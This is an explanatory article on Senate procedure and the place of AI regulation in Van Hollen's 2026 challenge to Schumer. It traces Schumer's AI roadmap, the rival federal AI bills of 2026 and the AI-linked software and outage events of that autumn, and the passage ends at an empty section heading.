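# AI regulation in Chris Van Hollen's 2026 challenge to Chuck Schumer for Senate Democratic leader

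## How Senate Democrats choose a leader and what the leader controls

On 1 December 2026, US Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen had entered the race shortly after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, and he made regulating artificial intelligence (AI) a main part of his case. Schumer will become Senate majority leader in January 2027 and will have more say than any other senator over which bills the chamber debates.

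### The election

The caucus elects the leader without a vote of the full Senate. The caucus, also called the Democratic Conference in party documents, includes all Senate Democrats and the independents who sit with them. *Rules for the Democratic Conference* (2017), which the caucus last revised in December 2022, sets out the procedure. Any member may nominate a candidate. The party whip, who ranks second in the leadership, presides in place of the leader, who normally chairs the caucus. When more than one candidate stands, members meet in person and vote by secret ballot, though absent members may vote by proxy. A candidate needs a majority of the members present and voting. If three or more stand and nobody wins a majority, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and the members vote again.

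Returning senators and senators-elect vote for leader, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Dems Set To Vote on Their Next Leader Tuesday* (2026). Departing senators do not, so the electorate is the caucus of the coming Congress. Behrmann's *Senate Dems dismiss talk of earlier leadership election; Schumer confident* (2026) put the number of newcomers at up to 13, depending on the last undecided race, which the Democrat won. Nearly a quarter of the voters had therefore never served under Schumer in the Senate.

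A candidate needs 29 votes if all 56 members vote. Absences and abstentions reduce that number because the rules count only those who vote. With the 50 votes reported on 1 December, 26 would have been enough. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) noted that it was unclear that day whether the other six members had been absent or had abstained.

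The rules also bar the caucus from electing its officers before the December that precedes a new Congress, so 1 December was the first day available. Some Democrats had floated a November vote, according to Behrmann. The caucus could have allowed one, since it can waive any of its rules by a simple majority, but several senators wanted to wait until the incoming senators could take part.

Senators vote for their leader in secret, which protects them from retaliation by the winner, whereas the House elects its speaker in an open floor vote. The Associated Press reported that some senators withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated for committee seats or leadership positions (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Public endorsements are therefore a poor guide to how the caucus divides. Past contests offer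 little comparison, since the previous contested election for the post was Tom Daschle against Chris Dodd in 1994 (Kight, *Schumer reelected as Senate Dem leader*, 2026).

### The seat count and the start of the term

The caucus chooses a Democratic leader, who is majority or minority leader depending on how many seats the party holds. Democrats gained a net nine seats in the midterms, which gives them 56 to the Republicans' 44, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026). The 56 include two independents.

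The number of Democratic seats took two weeks to settle. Alaska was the last state to produce a winner, and the Associated Press called its race for the Democrat Mary Peltola on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Two days later, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, still wrote only that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" in a letter to both candidates for leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Alaska certified the result on 23 November. Peltola won by 12,521 votes, or a little over four percentage points, which was far outside the range in which the state pays for a recount (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). Her opponents had until 3 December to contest the result in court.

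According to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Schumer remains minority leader until then.

### What the majority leader can do on the floor

Most of the majority leader's power rests on precedent and custom. The Senate's written rules favour the individual senator. The presiding officer must recognise whoever first asks to speak, and a senator who has the floor may make any motion the rules permit. In practice, if the majority leader and another senator seek recognition at the same moment, the majority leader gets the floor first, according to *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research agency that serves Congress. This priority lets the leader offer his motions before other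 senators can offer theirs.

By custom, the majority leader also decides what the Senate takes up. A bill reaches the floor if every senator consents or if the Senate agrees to a motion to proceed, which is a motion to begin considering it. Any senator may offer that motion, but the majority leader or someone acting for him offered all but 52 of the 866 made on legislation from 1979 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate* (2024).

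Those 52 motions show how hard it is to bring a bill to the floor when the leader does not want it there. Members of the minority party offered 49 of them, and senators in the leader's own party offered only three. Thirty-seven had special protection from delay, mostly because a statute guaranteed the Senate a chance to consider that kind of measure, which leaves 15 on ordinary terms in more than four decades. The Senate adopted 18 of the 52, and two of the measures became law, one on a nuclear waste site and one on the criminal code of the District of Columbia. A Democratic senator with an AI bill that the Democratic leader opposes therefore has almost no precedent for getting it to the floor this way.

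A majority leader who favours a bill can also help it bypass committee. Senators normally send a new bill to a committee, but Senate Rule XIV allows any senator to place it directly on the calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor. The majority leader uses the rule most, often for a prominent bill that its sponsors wrote outside the committee process, and usually only he can follow it with a motion to proceed. An AI bill could therefore reach the floor without a committee vote.

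The majority leader can also restrict amendments. The Senate does not generally require an amendment to concern the subject of the bill, so a senator might try to attach AI rules to an unrelated bill. To prevent this, the leader can offer amendments himself, one right after another, until they fill every available slot. Senators call this "filling the amendment tree". While the tree is full, nobody else can offer an amendment without unanimous consent. Complaints about how much the leader decides played some part in the contest, and Van Hollen proposed changing Senate procedure so that more bipartisan bills would get a vote.

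### What the leader cannot do alone

The majority leader cannot make his own members vote with him, because the caucus's rules bar both the leadership and the caucus itself from binding a member on any vote. He also cannot end a debate. Senators may speak for as long as they like on most questions, and opponents can filibuster by using that right to prevent a vote. A single senator can also refuse unanimous consent. Senators often signal this in advance with a "hold", a private notice to their party's leadership that they would object.

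The formal way to end a filibuster is cloture, the vote to end debate, which needs 60 of 100 senators for most bills. For a contested AI bill, the steps would run as follows:

1. The majority leader moves to proceed to the bill and at once files for cloture on that motion.
2. Two days of session later the Senate votes on cloture. If 60 senators agree, up to 30 more hours of debate follow before the Senate votes on whether to take up the bill.
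3. Once the bill is before the Senate, its opponents can filibuster again. The leader files for cloture a second time, and the same wait, the same threshold and another 30 hours apply.
4. The Senate votes on passage, where a simple majority is enough.

The table gives the votes at each stage with 56 Democrats, assuming all 100 senators vote. It also covers a presidential veto and a change to the Senate's standing rules.

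| Stage | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cloture on the motion to proceed | 60 | 4 |
| Cloture on the bill | 60 | 4 |
| Passage | 51 | 0 |
| Override of a veto | 67 | 11 |
| Cloture on a change to the standing rules | 67 | 11 |

Democrats would need at least four Republican votes for cloture, plus one more for each Democrat who defects. The cloture rule counts all senators in office, so missing the vote helps the bill's opponents as much as voting no. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which comes to 67 senators only if all 100 vote. If President Donald Trump vetoed an AI bill, Senate Democrats would need 11 Republicans to reach 67, and the bill would also need two-thirds of the House.

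Some Senate business is exempt from the 60-vote threshold. Precedents from 2013 and 2017 allow a simple majority to end debate on nominations, and some statutes limit debate on measures such as budget resolutions. A bill setting safety rules for AI companies would ordinarily not qualify for these exceptions.

The leader can keep most bills off the floor by not calling them up, but he needs votes from the other party to pass a contested one. According to the Congressional Research Service, this also affects scheduling, because floor time is short and a leader choosing between two bills tends to call up the one that already has 60 supporters. A senator who says that the next leader should "act on AI" may therefore be asking for two different things: floor time, which the leader largely controls, and a bipartisan majority, which he has to assemble.

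### Committees and who sits on them

The leader's influence is less direct in committee, where a bill usually goes before it reaches the floor. He appoints the chair and members of the caucus's Steering and Outreach Committee, after consulting other party officers and subject to a caucus vote. That committee recommends which Democrats sit on which Senate committees and who chairs them. The caucus approves or rejects the recommendations by secret ballot, and the full Senate makes the appointments formal. *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (Greene, 2024) describes the Steering Committee as led by the Democratic leader himself, although under the party's written rules he appoints its chair.

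The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments* explains that the floor leader can make some assignments and can promote party discipline by granting or withholding the seats that senators want. By custom, though, the Steering and Outreach Committee must give weight to seniority, members' preferences and earlier service, and a committee's longest-serving majority member traditionally becomes its chair. The leader may not chair a standing committee. A chair who got the post through seniority has some freedom to disagree with the leader about an AI bill.

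The type of committee also matters, since some can send bills to the floor and others can only study a subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) distinguishes three types:

- A **standing committee** is a permanent committee of one chamber that can write and approve bills in its field. The Senate had 16 in the Congress of 2025–2026.
- A **select committee** is one that a chamber creates for a particular subject, usually by a separate resolution, and its powers depend on that resolution. Some select committees only investigate, while others can also consider bills. Congress often uses them for new issues that cut across the fields of several standing committees.
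- A **joint committee** has members from both the House and the Senate. The four permanent ones carry out studies or administrative tasks and do not consider bills. Congress can decide otherwise: it gave the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, which existed for part of the Congress of 2011–2012, the power to consider legislative proposals.

The leader can also appoint temporary party committees to study a subject, with or without the caucus's approval. These report only to the caucus.

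### Terms from AI policy

A few terms recur in the AI proposals of 2026. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Independent evaluation, which Hickenlooper's letter called third-party evaluation, means that a body the developer does not control tests an AI model or the developer's practices. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this debate mainly advanced AI chips to China.

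## Schumer's record on AI before the contest, 2021 to autumn 2026

Schumer was majority leader from January 2021 to January 2025 and has been minority leader since. Democrats held 50 or 51 seats in those four years, so he needed nine or ten Republican votes to end debate on a contested bill. He led the Senate's broadest AI effort of that period, which produced nine private forums and a policy roadmap, but Congress passed no law setting safety rules for frontier model developers.

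### Chips and online competition

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States and supports scientific research. Schumer told the Senate on 10 December 2024 that he had conceived the bill with upstate New York in mind, and that the chipmaker Micron had that morning secured a $6.1 billion award to build there (Congressional Record, 2024). He named AI among the uses of Micron's chips, but the act was industrial policy and put no limits on AI developers.

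The act mattered to Schumer's later work on AI mainly as a precedent for working with Republicans. In a podcast interview on Audioboom, he called it his model for AI and recalled discussing it with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, while they exercised in the Senate gym. Young later joined Schumer's AI working group.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. According to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, the bill would stop digital platforms from using their market power to favour their own products over those of rivals. In November 2026 Van Hollen said it deserved consideration by the full Senate.

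### The briefings and AI Insight Forums of 2023

Schumer announced his plan for AI in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* (2023), had one part on aims and another on procedure. The aims were security, accountability, protecting the country's democratic "foundations", and explainability, meaning that a user can find out why an AI system gave a particular answer. He put innovation above all of these, calling it the framework's "north star".

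Schumer argued that ordinary hearings were too slow. Senators at a hearing question witnesses for five minutes each, often on unrelated points, and he thought AI would have changed by the time hearings produced a law. He therefore proposed "AI Insight Forums", where experts who disagreed would debate in front of senators. He also said that committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy, and he had asked their chairs the week before to look for Republican partners. He formed a group of four to run the effort with Young, the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and the Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

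The group first arranged three briefings for senators only. *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings* (2023) listed their subjects as the current state of AI, its future development, and its use by adversaries and by American defence and intelligence agencies. The briefing on adversaries, defence and intelligence was classified. It was originally announced as the third briefing but took place second, on 11 July 2023, and about 70 senators attended, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* (2023). The briefers included the deputy defence secretary and the director of national intelligence.

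The nine forums ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. The first was a general session, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part, according to *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, the roadmap the four senators later published (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024). The senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues.

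The roadmap's appendix lists everyone who attended the forums. Of the 31 participants in the opening forum, 16 came from technology companies, counting Bill Gates, Microsoft's former chief executive. They included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Three participants led labour organisations and three came from civil rights groups. At the forum on the workforce, five of the 15 participants represented unions and four represented companies.

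The group's summaries suggest that participants agreed more about government funding than about AI's risks. Everyone at the second forum wanted the government to spend at least what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had recommended for AI research and development. The forum on long-term risks included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the venture capitalist Martin Casado, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants there "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe, but mostly agreed that the subject needed more research.

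### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published the roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, which was the commission's figure. The group wanted Congress to reach that level as soon as possible and to use emergency appropriations to close the gap in the meantime. The roadmap's wording is "per year", but Jalonick (2024), in *Senators urge $32 billion in emergency spending on AI*, reported the sum as a total over three years, and Schumer himself spoke on the Senate floor of a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding".

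The money was for research across federal agencies, unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, and a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to computing power and data. The roadmap also sought funds for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI and setting voluntary standards, and for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. It called for defence spending too, but did not name an amount.

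The roadmap was much less definite about rules. It did support "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", and it favoured legislation on training workers. On most other questions it encouraged "the relevant committees" to consider, explore or review something. These are some of the matters that it left to them:

- when the government should require developers to have a model evaluated before release
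- whether the law needed new standards to hold AI developers liable for harm
- when, if ever, to put export controls on powerful AI systems themselves
- whether to ban AI for "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour, and whether to ban or tightly limit other uses

For frontier models, the group suggested rules based on what a system can do, rather than on its size or use. It did not say which capabilities should trigger which duties. It encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back any that fell short of industry standards, but proposed no penalty for ignoring this advice.

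Schumer planned to pass individual bills based on the roadmap as each gained support, rather than combine them into one large bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). A dispute over liability, for example, would then not delay a bill on research. But every bill would need its own committee approval and floor time, and the election was less than six months away.

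### Which recommendations became law

The Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out. That summer the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved several AI bills, and the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts* (2024), Schumer counted at least five AI bills that had advanced within two weeks. He also said that opponents had just blocked two election bills that Klobuchar had brought to the floor.

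None of these bills became law that year. By the end, the main obstacle was a few Senate Republicans, especially Ted Cruz of Texas, who was about to chair the Commerce Committee. They kept supporters from attaching several AI measures to larger bills that Congress had to pass, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One of these measures was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. It had industry support and a Republican co-sponsor, Young, but Cruz considered it an extension of President Joe Biden's regulatory approach. Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) had already reported in November that Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad.

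Schumer told the Senate on 10 December 2024 that he and the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to try to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after winning the November elections. He thanked Young and Rounds and blamed a "handful" of their colleagues. Reporting by Axios supports his account of the holdouts. It also shows that some of the trouble began earlier and in his own party, when the Commerce Committee, then under a Democratic chair, had to reschedule its session on AI bills several times.

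The table sets some of the roadmap's recommendations beside the bills that came closest to carrying them out.

| Recommendation | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consider laws on intimate images shared without consent and on harmful deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Became law on 19 May 2025 |
| The same | DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate in 2024; not law by December 2025 |
| Protect elections from false AI-generated content | Two bills that Klobuchar brought to the floor | Blocked in the Senate in 2024 |
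| Set up the National AI Research Resource | CREATE AI Act | Not law by December 2025 |
| Support the AI Safety Institute | Future of AI Innovation Act | Approved in committee in 2024; not law by December 2025 |

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only AI bill enacted by December 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Cruz sponsored it in the Senate, and it became law after Schumer had lost the majority, so it is hard to give the roadmap much credit for it. Congress also included provisions on military and intelligence use of AI in the 2026 defence authorization act, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The roadmap had asked for work in that area, but Congress passes a defence bill every year and might well have included AI anyway.

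### The argument over his method

In June 2023, before the forums began, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wrote to Schumer with the youth organisation Encode Justice. They welcomed his commitment to bipartisan legislation but asked him to open the meetings to the public and release the briefing materials. On the eve of the leadership vote, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer had given technology executives extraordinary access to senators while neither the press nor the public could check what the executives said. In their view, the report from the forums emphasised funding, contained little about guardrails and mentioned data centres once.

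Others had reached similar conclusions when the roadmap appeared. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions the following day, and most were unfavourable. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the opening forum, was among those who praised the roadmap.

The complaint about secrecy is largely fair. The working group published the names of participants, links to written statements and a summary of each forum, but the summaries are only a paragraph each and rarely identify who held which view. They do not show what Altman or Zuckerberg told the senators. The complaint about industry influence is fair for the opening forum, which had the most famous guests, but weaker for sessions such as the one on the workforce.

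Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the closed meetings helped to sink the legislation, because the public never understood the proposals well enough to press for them. This claim is harder to establish. The forums did not replace committee work, and Cruz's objection to the AI Safety Institute concerned the role of government. Public pressure might have moved him or other Republicans, but the institute's bill failed even though it already had support from both parties and from industry.

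Schumer had defended his approach when he presented the roadmap. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* (2024), and he called bipartisanship the only way to get anything done in the Senate. By his count, more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum, and he expected them to take what they had learned back to their committees. He also said the forums had put civil rights and labour leaders alongside executives so that each side had to answer the other.

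Schumer was right that he needed Republican votes, which explains why he shared the work with Young and Rounds. It does not fully explain why the roadmap was so vague about rules. The four senators also left spending decisions to committees, but still recommended an exact figure. If they had agreed on mandatory testing of frontier models, they could have recommended that too.

### In the minority, 2025 to autumn 2026

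After Schumer lost control of the Senate floor in January 2025, he could do little more on AI than argue for action and join other senators' bills. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts* (2025), he compared the release to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and called for more bipartisan work to keep the American lead.

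The Senate's most important AI vote of 2025 was on a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. House Republicans had passed it as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Governors and members of Congress from both parties objected.

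Cruz tried to save the measure by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their compromise would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image or likeness (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, 2025). Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, as co-sponsor (Whitford, *US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws*, 2025). Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Cruz voting in favor.

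The vote was too lopsided to show much about Schumer in particular. Blackburn's change of mind decided the outcome, and among Democrats, Cantwell later took the credit in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026). Almost no senator was willing to block state laws while Congress had so few of its own.

Schumer took up AI safety again in September 2026, as other members of Congress were promoting bills of their own. He asked the Trump administration for a classified briefing for all senators, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), and he wanted officials to answer questions on three subjects:

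1. **Frontier testing.** How does the administration test frontier models before their release, and how does it judge the most severe risks? Schumer complained that it had not published its testing framework.
2. **Exports.** What is it doing to keep advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, from reaching China?
3. **Cyber threats.** How will it protect hospitals, water systems, power grids, schools, elections and telecommunications from attacks that use AI?

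He said that Congress might have to act if the administration did not, but his statement included no new legislative proposal and no date for a briefing. He was asking the administration to explain its policy on testing more than two years after the roadmap called for committees to work out when testing should be compulsory.

Schumer was more specific about exports. Before President Xi Jinping of China visited Washington later that month, he urged Trump in a floor speech to restrict China's access to advanced American chips (FingerLakes1.com, *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China*, 2026). At a news conference on 23 September with fellow Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, he accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". The White House replied that Democrats had done nothing when the Biden administration let critical technologies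 go abroad (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Biden had also allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China.

Schumer had introduced a bill with Kim and two Republicans, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to get allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversarial nations. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own export controls to that country's equipment makers. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, a major supplier, and American industry groups lobbied against the bill. Senate Republicans still agreed to include it in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress had put off until after the midterm elections.

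## How AI became a campaign issue and an urgent one in Congress in 2026

House Democrats were arguing over a comprehensive AI bill three months before Schumer asked for a classified briefing on the technology. They disagreed mainly about preemption, but also about whether to make a deal with Republicans immediately or wait until Democrats held the majority. Over the next five months, software emergencies, anger about data centres and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia drew the attention of many people who had never followed AI legislation.

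### The June split over a compromise draft

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before they introduced a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft had four main parts:

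- **Duties for developers.** Large developers would have to address "catastrophic" risks from their models and disclose them, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit twice a year.
- **Preemption.** For three years, states could neither pass nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models".
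- **Existing programmes.** The draft would write current federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
- **Cybersecurity.** It would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through the fiscal year 2035 (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

The preemption clause was narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025, which would have suspended state rules without adding federal safety rules. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have preempted only state laws on developing models, for three years, and imposed federal duties in return. States could presumably still have regulated how people use AI, although the line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. Tech Times, however, described the draft as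 a freeze on consumer protections.

Trahan presented the draft as a balance between safety and innovation. A group of her fellow Democrats in the House, the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, rejected it the same day. The commission's leaders, Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not even serve as a basis for talks (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the preemption clause, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation. An AI safety group also complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

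Lieu, who was also vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, said the commission did not speak for the party's leaders. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but thought she had not built enough consensus among members and outside groups. He said the commission would have its own framework ready by the end of the year for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to use "when Democrats are in control next year". Democrats who expected to win had a reason to wait, because a majority would let them write the first draft themselves. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

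Trahan had accepted a clause that much of her own side opposed, but her compromise did not have firm Republican support either. Steve Scalise, who scheduled business on the House floor as majority leader, favoured preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill rather than to Obernolte.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with Senate Democrats, wanted to go much further than either group. In early June he announced a plan for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that would hold half of each major AI company. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions that hurt the public, and the fund could pay dividends to citizens. Sanders argued that companies had built AI from the public's writing, art and social media posts. Trump, who disagreed completely with Sanders about mandatory rules, told reporters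 the same week that he would soon talk to AI companies about federal stakes.

### The Sanders and Casar bill and Anthropic's draft

In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, and any system with certain "precursor" traits listed in the text. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

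The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would reach systems already in use. The bill is open to this objection because it covers precursors as well as superintelligence, so its reach depends heavily on how its list of traits is worded. Other opponents of a pause argued that it would hold back American innovation and help China, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was open to a pause if others could verify it and if it included China, which he thought unlikely.

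In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would prohibit one route to superintelligence and leave most present uses of AI alone. But AI already helps engineers write the code for new models, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work humans must do for it not to count as recursive self-improvement.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The bill provided for outside evaluation of models but did not require evaluators to be licensed. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

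Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They objected to its licensing and court provisions. If anyone may act as an evaluator, a developer could choose a lenient one. A government that must prove imminent catastrophe may find it hard to act on a danger that is serious but uncertain, and most warnings about new models look that way at first. Anthropic conceded that the bill's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

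Anthropic was also a major backer of a political network that called for stronger safeguards, which made the reaction to its draft awkward. By October, a Democrat who wanted to regulate frontier models could choose among a bipartisan compromise, a company's proposal and an outright ban, but prominent supporters of regulation had criticized each of them.

### Security flaws and the November outages

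Events outside Congress then made some of these risks easier to picture. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Once word of a flaw like this gets out, attackers can search for it while website owners rush to install the fix, or patch. Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that AI would let attackers exploit them before owners could patch their sites. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,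 but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers, which a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

In November, a nationwide halt grounded flights for hours, Microsoft customers lost core services for days, and Apple Pay, several banks and United Airlines had serious interruptions. The National Security Agency (NSA) also lost an internal network for classified information. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) linked these outages indirectly to AI. AI models were finding so many security flaws that organisations rushed to install patches, and the patches overwhelmed their systems.

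The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and NSA officials had given Congress that explanation. The fact-checking site Crosscheck examined the report the same day and found that it relied on three anonymous sources. According to Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the report. Crosscheck rated two of the report's claims unproven and a third misleading. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, blamed "new technology" running on very old computers and said he was 98 percent certain that no cyberattack was involved.

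Better evidence for the patch account came later. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that some patches for flaws found by AI had caused system failures. On 24 November Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, attributed the recent banking disruptions to security patching prompted by AI and assured customers that their money was safe (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). His statement makes the patch account credible for banks, but it does not explain what stopped the flights or brought down the NSA's network.

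The right response from Congress depends on what caused the bank failures. If attackers had used AI to shut down banks, the case for controlling powerful models would be fairly direct. Botched patches are instead a reason to maintain old systems better and to give more warning before developers or researchers disclose flaws. Still, both the PHP emergency and the bank failures followed from AI's growing ability to find weaknesses in software, and Schumer had already asked the administration in September about attacks that used this ability.

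### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, use a great deal of electricity. Voters also objected to their effect on power bills and nearby communities. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, as saying that AI companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout".

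*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. These votes are unusually direct evidence of opposition because people were deciding on data centres themselves, not on a candidate with many other positions. But they probably overstate national opposition, since they were held only in places where the issue had become heated enough to reach the ballot.

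Views on AI also followed party lines less closely than views on most issues. A Republican could oppose a local data centre without supporting federal safety rules, and a Democrat could want cheaper electricity without having any view on frontier models. Trump continued to promote data centre construction, and after the election he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

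### The Nvidia affair

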